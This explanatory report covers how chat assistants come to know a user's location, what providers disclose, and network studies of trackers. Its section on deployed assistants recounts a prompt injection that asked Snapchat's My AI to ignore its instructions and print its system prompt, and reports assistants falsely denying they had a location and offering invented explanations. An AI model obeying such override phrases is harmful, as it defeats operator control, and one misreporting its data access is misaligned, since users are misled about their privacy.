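# How language models learn and reveal where a user is

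## How a user's location can reach a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine a language model with ordinary software that manages accounts, searches the web and stores old conversations. An assistant sometimes gets a user's location roughly right even though the user never mentioned a place. For example, it may suggest a restaurant in the user's town or quote a price in their currency. Sometimes the surrounding software has passed the location to the model, and sometimes the model has inferred it from what the user wrote or uploaded.

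Three things are easy to confuse: what the provider (the company that runs the assistant) holds about a user's location, what reaches the model, and what the output reveals to other people. For example, a provider may store a user's address but never send it to the model. Even when the model is given the user's city, its output may not mention it.

### The context

A model has only two sources of information, its training and its context. Training ended before the conversation began and supplied general knowledge. The context is all the text and images available to the model when it writes a reply, including parts the user does not see. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. A model can learn from training that the Austrian city of Graz has trams, but it can learn only from the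 context that a particular person is in Graz this morning.

Software assembles the context for each reply. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) lists the context's usual contents: system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. The system instructions, or system prompt, come from the operator, who built the assistant. They precede the user's first message and are normally hidden from the user. The model has no GPS receiver and no access to the network connection. If it correctly names the user's town, either the context contained the town or clues to it, or the model made a lucky guess.

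### The routes into the context

The most direct route is through the internet address (IP address) that every device sends when it loads a chat page, so that the page can be sent back to it. The operator's software can look up the address in a database, get a place name, and write that name into the system prompt. This is location metadata, meaning information about the user's location that comes from the connection, device or account rather than from what the user wrote. *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces one such line from the programmer Simon Willison's ChatGPT account, "User is currently in United States", with a caution that a VPN could make it wrong. Researchers imitate such lines in experiments. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a system prompt that describes "a helpful assistant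 for a user in" a given place, and also tried putting a block of profile facts before the user's message. With the user's permission, a phone can supply a much more precise position, accurate to within about five metres under open sky according to APNIC Labs' *Where are you?*.

A tool's settings can also contain the user's location. In a tool call, the model sends a request to other software, such as web search, and the result is added to the context. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a setting for the user's approximate location, with fields for country, region, city and time zone. Anthropic's *Web search tool* has the same fields. In OpenAI's example, the city is set to London and the question is "What are the best restaurants near me?" The search returns a list of London restaurants, although the question doesn't mention London, and the model writes its answer with that list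 in its context. In a screenshot that Willison published, the one-word prompt "weather" brought back a forecast for Half Moon Bay, California. According to Anthropic, tool results also remain in the context for later turns, so a location from a weather search is still there when the user moves on to an unrelated topic.

An assistant with memory stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, distinguish memories the user asked the assistant to keep from memories the software infers from past chats. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memory entries from 766 users. Most were mundane, and ChatGPT had often written them automatically, but some held enough detail to re-identify the person. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who has mentioned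 being vegan and living in San Francisco. If that user later asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco. This involves no address lookup, so it can still happen when location sharing is off. The remembered location can also be out of date, so a user who moved in June may still get suggestions for the old neighbourhood in October.

Account data is another source of location information. Google, for example, lets people save their home and work addresses, and uses the exact address for a search when it estimates that the person is there. Account data reaches a model only if software copies it into the context or uses it in a tool call.

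Users can reveal their location in their own words, without software supplying it. Some people state where they are, but more imply it by mentioning a tram line or a school holiday in an odd week, or by using a regional word for a bread roll. Inferring a personal fact from text or images that do not state it is called attribute inference. It relies on both the context, which contains the clue, and training, which gives the model the knowledge that links the tram line to a town.

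An uploaded photograph can reveal where it was taken through both the metadata hidden in the file and visible details such as street signs, shopfronts and hills. A phone's camera records the time in the metadata, along with the coordinates if the camera app has permission. A model that accepts images processes the pixels, so the coordinates stay out of its context unless software copies them in as text or the model opens the file with a tool. The provider may still hold them. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, for example, lists photo metadata among the data the company collects. Deleting the metadata before uploading removes the coordinates but leaves the visible details in the picture.

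Other, weaker clues narrow down a user's location without naming a place. Operators have harmless reasons to send them. For example, a model needs the date and time zone to interpret "tomorrow". DuckDuckGo sends model providers the date, time zone and preferred system of units with requests from its chat service, Duck.ai. Google notes, in connection with advertising, that a browser's time zone and the language of a page can help to estimate a country. A time zone alone may cover a hundred million people, but combining clues narrows the location further. Fahrenheit and Chicago time suggest the middle of the United States, and German text with Zurich time suggests German-speaking Switzerland. Standard time-zone labels, such as "America/Chicago", contain the name of a city, but that city represents the whole zone and may be a thousand kilometres from the user.

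### One request, part by part

The request below is invented, and it is more detailed than most real ones so that it includes every route. A woman in Graz asks in German whether it will stay dry until noon and attaches a photograph taken from her window. The table shows the context when the model writes its final answer, after a weather tool has returned its result.

| Part of the context | Content | Route | What it gives away |
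|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tuesday, 3 November 2026; time zone Europe/Vienna; metric units | Location metadata, weak clues | Probably Austria |
| System prompt | User is in or near Graz, Austria (estimated from internet address) | Location metadata | City |
| System prompt | Saved place "home": Musterstraße 12, 8020 Graz | Account data | Address |
| Stored facts | Rents a flat in the Lend district; cycles to work | Memory | Neighbourhood |
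| User's message | "The 4 isn't running again, so I'm walking. Will it stay dry until noon?" (in German) | User's own words | A German-speaking town with a line 4 |
| Photograph | Rooftops, with a clock tower on a wooded hill behind them | Visible content of an image | City, and roughly which side of the hill |
| Tool result | Forecast for postcode 8020: rain from 11:00 | Location held by a tool | Part of the city |

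The table omits the file's hidden coordinates because, in this example, the provider received them with the upload but no software passed them to the model. The user typed no place name. If the operator deleted the line about Graz, the model could still infer the city from any one of the saved address, the memory, the photograph and the forecast. In a request with no account, memory or tools, that line could be the only clue to the city.

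### IP geolocation and its errors

IP geolocation estimates where a device is by looking up its internet address in a database. Internet addresses don't have geography built in, as telephone numbers once did with their country and area codes, so someone has to compile the database. APNIC Labs describes how compilers do this. They start with the registries that hand out blocks of addresses, which record the holder's country, though the holder's office may be far from where the addresses are used. They add files in which network operators list their own address ranges with a country, region and city. They also time signals between machines, because a short delay implies a short distance, and read place names and airport codes in the names of network equipment. They then use a set of rules to resolve conflicting evidence and choose one best estimate for each range.

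A whole range of addresses therefore gets a single location. This causes errors with mobile carriers, which share one public address among many subscribers and move addresses around. MaxMind, one of the main database vendors, says in *IP geolocation accuracy* that an address may pass between users hundreds of kilometres apart within minutes. A VPN routes traffic through a server elsewhere, so the lookup returns the server's location, which may be in another country. Company networks can unintentionally cause the same error when an employee working at home connects through the office. An aircraft using Starlink's satellite service keeps the same public address for the whole flight, according to APNIC Labs.

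The best recent measurement comes from Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*. They took 37,302 observations from 175 countries in February and March 2026, each pairing an internet address with a known position, and looked the addresses up in four databases. The median errors were:

| Database | Fixed lines | Mobile networks |
|---|---|---|
| IP2Location | 3 km | 186 km |
| IPinfo | 8 km | 179 km |
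| MaxMind GeoLite2 | 13 km | 204 km |
| DB-IP | 16 km | 207 km |

For a home or office line, the estimate is usually in or near the right city, but for a mobile network it is typically in the wrong one. In the worst tenth of fixed-line cases, the error was hundreds of kilometres. Depending on the database, 9 to 20% of estimates in Europe and 8 to 22% in the Americas were more than 100 km off, compared with 53 to 61% in Asia and 66 to 72% in Africa. The country was wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. MaxMind similarly puts its industry's accuracy at above 99% for countries (especially when VPN use is excluded), 55 to 80% for states or provinces, and 20 to 75% for cities.

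Nabi and colleagues trace much of the error to the size of the IP address ranges. About 70% of the mobile ranges they examined contained devices more than 100 km apart, and no single point can be right for every device in such a range. IP2Location's commercial database had the same 186 km median error on mobile networks as its free one.

These figures may not carry over to people using a chat assistant. The known positions belonged to volunteers' measuring devices and to schools, which are not a sample of ordinary users. The study also excluded any address that appeared in more than one place, to remove VPNs and shared addresses. This made for a cleaner test of the databases, but many real users have such addresses, and the error for them is probably larger. A model that receives the line "the user is in Graz" gets no information about this uncertainty unless the operator includes it.

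### Who may learn the location

The provider receives the internet address of every connection, regardless of what the model receives. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location*, users can switch off location for features such as search, but the company still infers a country or region for security. The setting therefore only changes what reaches the model. When the operator and the model's provider are separate companies, the operator can keep the user's internet address from the provider, as DuckDuckGo does by removing it before passing on a request.

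A model "learning" a location means having it in context while generating a reply. The next conversation will not include the location unless memory or some other route supplies it again.

Search and tool partners receive whatever the query contains. When a request for restaurants "near me" becomes "top restaurants San Francisco", the search company learns that somebody in San Francisco is looking for a restaurant. OpenAI says it doesn't send the user's IP address or account information with the query. Links can also reveal a user's location, though less obviously. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car-search site with "London" in the web address, which shows the site where the user lives when they click it.

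A tracker is code that runs in the chat page and comes from an advertising or analytics company. The user's browser sends its internet address directly to the tracker's server, as it would on a news site, without going through the model. Jazlan and colleagues found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company.

People who read a published output see only the text. If a user asks for a short story and the model sets it in the town from the system prompt, anyone who reads the story online has a clue to the user's location that the user never meant to give. Location leakage occurs when a model names the place it was given in reply to a request unrelated to place. Outputs can also contain subtler clues to what was in the context. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer of outputs could tell if a particular stored memory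 had been in the context. At the same rate of false alarms, its method caught 1.7 times as many cases as a language model asked to judge the text. The test checked for a known candidate memory, which is easier than recovering an unknown home town.

Finally, a stranger can copy someone's posts or holiday pictures into an assistant and ask where that person lives. The person may never have used a chatbot. The assistant has only what they published to work from, so their internet connection isn't involved and no permission setting applies.

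### City, neighbourhood, address

The harm a location can do depends partly on how many people share it. The people who fit everything an observer knows about the user form the anonymity set, and the observer cannot tell which of them is the user. A large city leaves hundreds of thousands of people in the set. A neighbourhood leaves a few thousand, and adding a job, an age and an unusual dog breed can reduce that to one. An address leaves one household and also lets a stranger turn up at the door.

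Organizations that handle location data limit its precision to avoid identifying individuals. Google describes a "general area" as larger than three square kilometres and containing at least 1,000 users. APNIC Labs reports that MaxMind will not state an uncertainty radius below five kilometres. The standard format for operators' location files has dropped postal codes, because a full American one can identify a city block or even a single recipient.

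Counting the people who share a location works less well as a measure of privacy in two situations. The first is a small town. "City level" location gives little protection in a place with 400 inhabitants, where the town's name and an occupation may be enough to identify someone. The second is when the observer already knows who the person is, because the count assumes an observer who knows the location and is trying to identify the person. A violent former partner, for example, may need only the name of the city to find someone who is hiding from him.

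## What companies say they collect and give to the model

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all estimate roughly where a user is from the user's IP address, and with permission they can also use the phone's location. The companies explain this in privacy policies, help pages and developer guides, which mostly describe what the company collects and only occasionally what reaches the model. The main documents are OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) with its questions and answers, and several Anthropic help pages for different accounts and phones. The table compares the consumer versions of the three assistants.

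| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources used by default | Internet address | Internet address, general area of the device, saved home or work address | Internet address |
| Finest level with permission | Exact address | Precise device location | Current device location, precision not stated |
| What the user can switch off | Device location, or on phones just its precise form | Precise device location, separately for each app | Use of the internet address for search; device location |
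| What stays on | Estimate from the internet address (no switch described) | Collection of a general area | Country or region, for security |
| What the chat history keeps | Place names and maps | Place names | A record that Claude used the location tool |

### Location used by default

OpenAI says it estimates the general area a device connects from to protect accounts, for instance by detecting an unusual login, and to give more accurate answers. The wording is the same in its European policy. On its help page about search, OpenAI says the estimate may be a country, state or city. It separately lists the user's time zone and country among the data it collects about how people use its services.

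Google's default is broader. Google says location data "is always collected" when someone uses Gemini, because answering a question such as "What's the weather?" requires a location. The data can come from the person's internet address or from a home or work address saved in their Google account. An internet address on a mobile network often points to the wrong city, while a saved home address is exact but wrong whenever its owner is travelling. Google doesn't explain which one Gemini uses when they differ. It also describes the default as a "general area" but doesn't make clear whether software reduces a saved address to an area before the model gets it.

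Where European data protection law applies, Google cites "legitimate interests" as a legal ground for using location to make answers more relevant. This ground doesn't require the user's consent, although users may have a right to object.

Anthropic describes two estimates of a user's location. The optional one, used for features such as search, can be as precise as a city. The mandatory one, used for security, is no more precise than a country or region. Anthropic bases the mandatory estimate on the internet address and unnamed "other signals", and also uses it to show the features available in the user's region. OpenAI also lists security and better answers as purposes, but it describes a single estimate that serves both.

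### Precise location and permission

ChatGPT gained access to device location on March 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The feature is off by default, and parents can disable it for a teenager through parental controls. Enabling it also turns on precise location, which OpenAI says can be as specific as an exact address. On a phone, the user can then turn off precise location and still share an approximate one. Someone who only wants to correct a wrong city will therefore share their exact position unless they also change that second setting.

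Gemini also needs permission to get a precise location from the device. On Android, the Google app hosts Gemini, so Gemini has whatever location permission the user gave that app, perhaps long before Gemini existed. Google says that even if the precise-location setting in the Google app is off, Gemini may still receive a precise location from another Google service, such as Maps or Android Auto, to fulfil a request. For example, if a driver has denied the Google app her precise location but allowed Maps to use it, Maps may supply her position when she asks Gemini for the nearest petrol station. To prevent this, she would have to change the setting in Maps as well. Gemini can also send a precise location to Maps. Gemini in Google Messages has no access to precise location.

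Anthropic's statements about Claude and location differ by account type and date. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Does Claude use my team members’ location?*, a page for business customers, stated that the company "currently does not collect precise location data" from sources such as GPS, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. That no longer reliably describes the consumer phone apps. The autumn 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* and *Use Claude with Android apps* state that Claude can request the phone's current location when a question calls for it, and that the user can allow this once, allow it always or refuse.

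Anthropic doesn't state how precise this location is. Its sample requests include finding hardware stores within five miles and coffee shops within walking distance, and the latter would need more than a city name. Members of Team and Enterprise plans cannot use the location tool, so the 2025 statement may still be accurate for them. The 2025 page for consumers is less outdated, because it told phone users to manage location in their device settings, which is still how it works. By then, Anthropic's consumer privacy policy also mentioned device location, a change that the company's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) dates to October 8, 2025.

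The Meta AI app also manages the company's smart glasses, so its location permission serves several purposes. On certain phones, Meta requires the permission to connect to the glasses over Wi-Fi and import pictures. The permission also lets the app add locations to photographs and give directions. If the user chooses "always allow", the app can use the phone's location while the user is wearing the glasses, even when the phone's screen is off.

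### From "near me" to San Francisco

In OpenAI's restaurant example, ChatGPT uses the user's IP address to estimate that they are in the San Francisco area. It may then replace "near me" with the city's name and send the new query to a search provider without the IP address.

After looking at the first results for a question, ChatGPT may send more specific queries to other providers, so more than one company may learn the user's city. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it only writes the location into the query or sometimes sends it alongside the query.

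If the provider receives only the query "top restaurants San Francisco" and not the user's internet address, it cannot tell which of the city's many ChatGPT users asked, or whether the same person asked something else the day before. More specific queries weaken this protection. When memory supplies the city, as for the vegan user in San Francisco, it can also add a personal fact that wasn't in the question, which narrows down who could have asked.

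Memory and the internet address can also conflict, as when the same user asks for nearby restaurants during a trip to Chicago but the stored fact still places them in San Francisco. OpenAI says only that a saved location "may also influence search results", and it advises users who get results for the wrong area to put the city, neighbourhood or postal code in the question. When the user is at home, both sources indicate San Francisco, so the user cannot tell from the answer which one supplied the city.

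Besides search providers, OpenAI may share the user's location with companies that supply business listings or weather reports. It says it takes steps to minimize the information it shares, but doesn't specify whether these companies may receive the coordinates of a user who has turned on precise location. Google likewise lists location among the data Gemini exchanges with connected apps. Apps from other companies handle that data under their own privacy policies.

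### What the settings change

ChatGPT's location setting, under Data controls, determines what the device shares. OpenAI describes no similar setting for the location it estimates from the internet address, though it says a VPN may change that estimate. Turning off device location also does not affect memory. A temporary chat does not use memory by default, but since August 2026 users have been able to start a personalized temporary chat that does, according to OpenAI's release notes. A user who wants ChatGPT to have no location would have to deal with the device, the connection and memory separately, and avoid revealing the place in the conversation.

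Gemini users can manage each app's location permission, but they can't use Gemini without Google collecting some information about their location. Changing Gemini's settings doesn't change other Google settings, so Location History, for example, may continue to save a person's movements while they use other Google services.

Of the three, only Claude has a documented switch to stop search from using the user's internet address. It is in the privacy settings, labeled "Location Metadata" according to a guide from DeleteMe, which sells privacy services. Anthropic says that administrators of business accounts can turn it off for the whole organization and that members can turn it off for themselves. The switch doesn't control the location tool in the phone apps, so if a user turns it off on the website, Claude could still have standing permission to read their phone's position.

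### What remains afterwards

OpenAI says it deletes precise location data after using it to answer. The answer, including the names of nearby places, stays in the chat history until the user deletes it. Maps stay too, although OpenAI removes the user's precise position from them. If an answer lists three cafés within a few minutes' walk, anyone who later reads the conversation can work out roughly where the user was. OpenAI's help page makes an exception for such details, saying the company doesn't store the precise location separately "outside of what information is included in your ChatGPT conversation and context".

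Providers also keep locations in records unrelated to chats. OpenAI says that since September 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to view a security history that lists sign-ins with their time, location and device, though some details may be approximate or missing. This history shows part of the data OpenAI holds, but it is not evidence that the model receives any of it.

Google doesn't store a device's precise location in the user's Gemini activity. It stores a general area instead, subject to the minimum size and number of users described earlier. But the same page also lists the internet address and the home or work address among the location information in saved activity. Google may just be listing the sources of the general area, but the page doesn't make this clear. If an answer names the user's city, that name stays in the conversation as ordinary text.

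How long Google keeps this data depends on a setting called Keep Activity. When it is on, Google deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. When it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. If human reviewers have examined a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account but keeps it for up to three years, along with related data such as location information, even if the user deletes the original conversation.

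When Claude uses the location tool, the conversation keeps a record of that use, as it does for other tools. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the record includes the position that the phone returned. Consumers who let Anthropic use their chats to improve its models also agree to a longer, five-year retention period, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. A city or street mentioned in one of those chats could therefore remain on the company's systems after the user has moved.

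### The location setting for developers

Many people use these models through an assistant that another business has built. OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't cover content that the company processes for such business customers. The business that runs the assistant decides whether to find out where its users are and whether to give that information to the model.

Developers can pass on a user's location through a setting in the OpenAI and Anthropic search tools, which both companies call user_location. In OpenAI's version, the city and region are free text, and a developer can fill in only some fields, such as just the country. Anthropic requires the developer to label the location "approximate". Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 still describes the same design.

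Neither tool has a field for coordinates or a street address, which encourages developers to send a coarse location, but a developer could still type a neighbourhood or even a street into a free-text city field. The companies also don't specify where the developer should get the city. It could come from an internet address, a delivery address or the user's answer to a question, and the user may have no way of knowing which.

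The operator sends the setting with individual requests, so it can change the setting or leave it out as the conversation goes on. In Anthropic's sample code, a user asks about today's weather in San Francisco and then whether to expect rain later in the week. The code attaches San Francisco to both requests, although the second question doesn't name a place.

Developers can see more of the search process than ordinary users can. OpenAI's tool usually returns the search queries along with the answer, and Anthropic's sample response also includes the query. A developer can therefore set the city to London, ask for restaurants "near me" and check whether "London" appears in the query. If it does, the model probably had the city when it wrote the query, though software could have added it afterwards. If it doesn't, the tool may have passed the location directly to the search engine, and the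 model could still learn the city from the results.

### The missing text

None of these documents gives the exact words about location that the consumer assistants place in the context. In its San Francisco example, OpenAI says that "ChatGPT" determines the area and rewrites the question, but that name covers both the model and the software around it. The software might put "San Francisco" in the system prompt before the model writes the query, or it might add the city to a query the model has already written, without giving the city to the model. The user would see the same restaurants either way. The difference matters when the user asks for something unrelated, such as a short story, because the city can influence the story only if it is in the context.

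The wording could also matter, because a model that receives only a city name has less reason for caution than one that is also told the city is an estimate from the internet address, to be used only for local questions. The documents are no clearer about weaker clues, such as local time. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had "a better sense of your local time", but the announcement doesn't make clear whether the model now receives only a clock time or a more specific time-zone label.

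Companies also often say they "may" use an address or share a location, which reserves the right to do so without specifying how often or in which cases. The pages also change over time. On March 31, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* (2026) described the new feature as available on iPhones and the web, with Android to follow. OpenAI's entry dated March 26 now includes Android, so the company may have edited it after publication.

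Outsiders can test some of the companies' statements. A user can turn a setting off and see whether local results change, and some users have gotten assistants to output their system prompts. Researchers can record what a browser sends to the provider and to trackers. But they can't observe whether OpenAI keeps its promise to withhold the internet address from search providers, because that traffic goes directly between the companies' servers. Checking it would take access to OpenAI's systems or a search provider willing to disclose what it receives. Checking OpenAI's promise to delete precise locations would also take access to its systems.

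## What users and network researchers have observed in deployed assistants

### My AI and the nearest McDonald's

My AI is a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat and runs on OpenAI's models. Snapchat's owner, Snap, launched it for paying subscribers in February 2023 and announced in April that all 750 million monthly users would get it. Users then posted screenshots in which My AI denied knowing where they were, then gave the location of the nearest McDonald's. One set of screenshots drew more than a million views on Twitter. Kahn and Robison got similar results in their own conversations with the chatbot (*Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*, 2023).

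Each time David An, a software developer and mathematics student at the University of Illinois, asked My AI about his location, he got the same denial, which began, "I do not have access to your location information." An then tried a prompt injection, a message meant to make a model disregard its operator's instructions. He asked My AI to ignore its earlier instructions and output their first lines. The output showed that the system prompt included the user's city and local time, along with a rule not to mention the location "unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue".

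Kahn and Robison inferred that Snap had told My AI to deny having the location. *The Snapchat My AI prompt* (Thompson, 2023) gives a fuller text of the instructions, credited to users of Reddit and Twitter. It states where "your friend" is and what time it is, and includes the rule about mentioning the place, but contains no order to deny anything. It does tell the model to write like a real friend, and a friend texting from somewhere else wouldn't normally know where you are. The denial may have come from that role and the rule together. One sentence in Thompson's text breaks off halfway, so the full instructions could still have included an order to deny.

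A city name doesn't fully explain how My AI found the nearest McDonald's, either, because that usually takes a more precise position and a list of places. Snap's *An Explainer* (2023), published on April 26, states that My AI could use Snapchat's information about the user's location and recommend places from Snap Map, the map in the app. These could have supplied the position and the list. So My AI probably learned the user's location in two ways, from a line of text and from a lookup.

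A Snap spokesperson first said that My AI "may be able to provide location-based responses" if the user had given Snapchat permission, and that an experimental chatbot sometimes gets things wrong. Snap later said that My AI collected no new location information and that the company had changed it to make clear whether it had a user's location. Snap also warned that My AI might take a little time to register that someone had stopped sharing their location. A user who switched sharing off and tested My AI immediately could therefore still get a recommendation for a nearby restaurant and wrongly conclude that the setting did nothing.

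Many users accused My AI of lying or gaslighting. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Kahn and Robison that this misunderstands chatbots, because lying requires intent and a chatbot only puts together statistically likely words. But she thought it "very reasonable" to expect a chatbot to relay its privacy settings correctly. Snap's product description did disclose My AI's access to city-level location, but she said the company could have explained its data collection better. The denial was false whether or not it counts as a lie, and a user who believed it had no reason to check the app's permissions.

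### ChatGPT in November 2024

Shortly after OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, Willison (2024) asked the assistant to repeat the part of its system prompt about the search tool. According to the text it returned, the model should use the tool for questions that depend on the user's location, such as those about weather, local businesses or events. The text didn't include a location. The prompt "weather" still returned a forecast for Half Moon Bay, so the model may have received the location only through the search results, after other software had made the search local.

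Willison's next test didn't fit this explanation. He asked ChatGPT for his current IP address and got the right one, with citations to websites that show visitors their address. But if OpenAI's servers had visited those sites, the sites would have shown the address of a data centre. The correct address can't have been a lucky guess, since there are about four billion possible addresses of that type, so some software must have supplied it. Willison couldn't reproduce the result.

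Another user, Dominik Peters, asked ChatGPT to write out all the metadata in its system message. The reply listed the date and time, the time zone Europe/Paris, the town of Nanterre and a public IP address. A model guessing from the time zone would more likely have named Paris than Nanterre, one of its suburbs. Willison thought the IP address was in the system prompt. But the screenshot shows a "Sources" button, which suggests that ChatGPT may have run a search, so the details could have come with a tool result. OpenAI could also have been giving different users different prompts. Willison wrote that he "never got to the bottom" of it.

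Other users described the experience without knowing its cause. In *How did ChatGPT determine my location?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user in Britain had told ChatGPT only their country, but it suggested looking for a product five miles away. Another user asked only whether a certain kind of product existed, and the answer ended with advice on shopping around their town. That user was not logged in, so memory is an unlikely source of the location.

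### Meta AI, Gemini and a header for Nashville

In 2024 the developer Jerrod Lew asked Meta AI for the nearest McDonald's, and it named one that he said was right next to him. When he asked how it had found the place, it denied having access to his real-time location and called the match a "coincidence" and a "lucky guess", according to 80 Level's *Facebook's ChatGPT-Like AI Knows Your Location*. He got much the same result when he asked about Dunkin'. Two matches in a row make a lookup far more likely than luck. Lew suspected that the location came from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which would make it a tool result, but this is unconfirmed because nobody extracted the system prompt.

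Unlike Lew, Guido_Fraga hadn't asked for anything nearby. In *Gemini Skews Responses with Location Data*, a post on Google's developer forum, Guido_Fraga describes asking Gemini from Australia for "a scary campfire story" and getting one about an Aboriginal spirit in the Outback, with local plants, animals and place names. Guido_Fraga attributed this to software putting a location based on the internet address into the context. That is plausible, because few writers would set a campfire story in Australia without a reason to think of the country. But a single story without a comparison can't rule out chance or some other clue, such as the account's settings. Measuring the effect would take many stories, with and without the location.

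In another case from the ChatGPT thread, a marketing copywriter was travelling while preparing a page for a client in Nashville, and ChatGPT put the name of the city where the writer was staying into a heading. If the writer had missed it, the error would have appeared on the client's website. This was location leakage, because the writer's location was irrelevant to a page about Nashville. ChatGPT's explanation was that it had picked a city at random because it lacked the business's location.

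These reports all describe past behavior. Snap changed My AI within days, and ChatGPT has since added a permission for device location. The reports are also a biased sample, because people post the surprisingly accurate answers and not the many more ordinary ones.

In a 2026 test, Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Genspark's answer offered options "near you" and included an embedded Google map whose web address contained the user's exact words. The user's browser loads such a map directly from Google, so Google can work out where "near me" is from the user's connection. The model could write "near you" without having any location in its context.

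### Why an assistant denies knowing a location

At least three mechanisms can lead an assistant to deny knowing where a user is and then give a local answer. One is an instruction from the operator. My AI's rule was mild, but a model that follows it closely could answer "do you know where I am?" with a denial to avoid naming the place.

Sometimes the denial is true when the model writes it, because only a tool has the location. The model in Willison's "weather" conversation may have had no town to report before the forecast came back. A participant in the forum thread defended ChatGPT's statement as correct because the web application has the user's internet address and the model doesn't. Another replied that this was perhaps technically right but "experientially misleading". Both have a point, because the user asks about the product and the model's answer covers only one component of it.

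Training can also teach an assistant to deny having access to personal data, because the example conversations companies train it on may include such disclaimers. A disclaimer may have been accurate during training but become false once an operator added the user's city to the system prompt. ChatGPT's replies in the thread ruled out "IP addresses, GPS data, or any other location-tracking mechanisms", which reads like a stock disclaimer, though the wording alone doesn't prove that it was one.

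Someone who controls the context could separate these explanations with simple experiments.

| Explanation | Where the location is at the time of the denial | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | In the context | Delete the instruction, keep the location and ask again |
| Location held only by a tool | Outside the context | Ask before and after a search that returns local results |
| Trained habit | Possibly in the context | Supply a location with no instruction about it and ask |

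People outside the company can run rough tests of why an assistant denies knowing a user's location. A user can open a new chat with memory off, ask where they are, request the weather and then ask again. If the assistant now names the town, the weather search probably supplied it. If it still denies knowing after giving a local forecast, missing information can't be the reason, which leaves an instruction or a habit. A developer can put a city in their own system prompt and see whether the model acknowledges it, although the consumer product may use a different prompt or model version. One forum participant proposed connecting through a VPN. If the suggested town changes to match the VPN server's location, the assistant's information comes from the internet address, but this doesn't explain the denial.

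For My AI, the extracted prompt rules out the tool explanation for the city, because the city was in the context. It doesn't show whether the rule, the friend's role or a trained habit produced the denial. The evidence on Meta AI is compatible with all three mechanisms.

Asking the model is a much weaker test. A model has no access to the software that assembled its context, so unless someone has labelled a piece of text with its origin, the model can only produce a plausible explanation. In the British user's conversation, for example, ChatGPT first attributed the location to earlier chats, but the user looked through them and found nothing. It then said the match was a mistake, agreed that a mistake was extremely improbable, and ended by calling the situation a "paradox".

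A second person in the same thread pressed harder, accusing ChatGPT of lying, and eventually got the plausible explanation that the search engine had localized its results to the network's general region. This fits OpenAI's help page at the time, which said it might share a general location with search providers. But ChatGPT had used the word "coincidence" earlier in the same conversation, and the user stopped asking when an answer satisfied them, so the model's explanation adds almost no evidence beyond the help page.

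Asking a model to copy out its instructions is more reliable than asking it to explain itself. Willison was confident in his extract because, in his experience, models are very good at repeating earlier text from the same conversation. An extract is more trustworthy when separate conversations produce the same wording, or when it contains something the model couldn't have guessed. The absence of a location from an extract is weaker evidence, because a tool may supply one later.

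### Recording what the browser sends

Two research groups studied chat assistants in May 2026 by recording the traffic that leaves the user's device. This method shows which outside companies receive data about the conversation, which no user could learn from the replies, but it can't reveal what is in the model's context.

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks in Madrid, examines ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. The researchers tested all nine in the browser and all but Gemini as Android apps. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers worked in Spain, with Chrome and a modified Pixel phone, and used health-related prompts. They varied the cookie choice, the type of account and whether the user shared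 the chat. They ran each combination once, because pilot runs had given the same result every time.

All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. The researchers counted 124 outside domains belonging to 44 organizations, 34 of which they classified as advertising and tracking services. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on data derived from the conversation.

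The group at Stony Brook University in New York covered more services under a narrower range of conditions. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested the websites of 25 general chatbots and 17 specialized ones for education, health and law. They connected from the eastern United States, used free accounts and accepted all cookies. In each session they submitted two prompts in separate chats, switched between the chats, and searched the outgoing traffic for the full prompt and the title the service had given the chat. They then repeated the actions one at a time in a modified browser that logs what each script reads, to find out which action had triggered each transfer.

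| | Oliveira and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 9 websites, 8 Android apps | 42 websites |
| Place and time | Spain, May 2026 | Eastern US, May 6–20, 2026 |
| Cookies | Ignored, rejected or accepted | Accepted |
| Sent chat titles to outside companies | 3 websites | 21 websites |
| Sent the user's exact words | Grok, for shared chats; Perplexity's Android app | 9 websites |
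| Sent links to chats | 5 websites | Not counted |

The shares differ partly because the Stony Brook list includes many small services, while the Madrid list consists of the best-known assistants. The groups also defined "outside companies" differently. Gemini sends chat titles to Google's own analytics service, which Oliveira and colleagues counted as a transfer to a third party but Bekos and colleagues did not.

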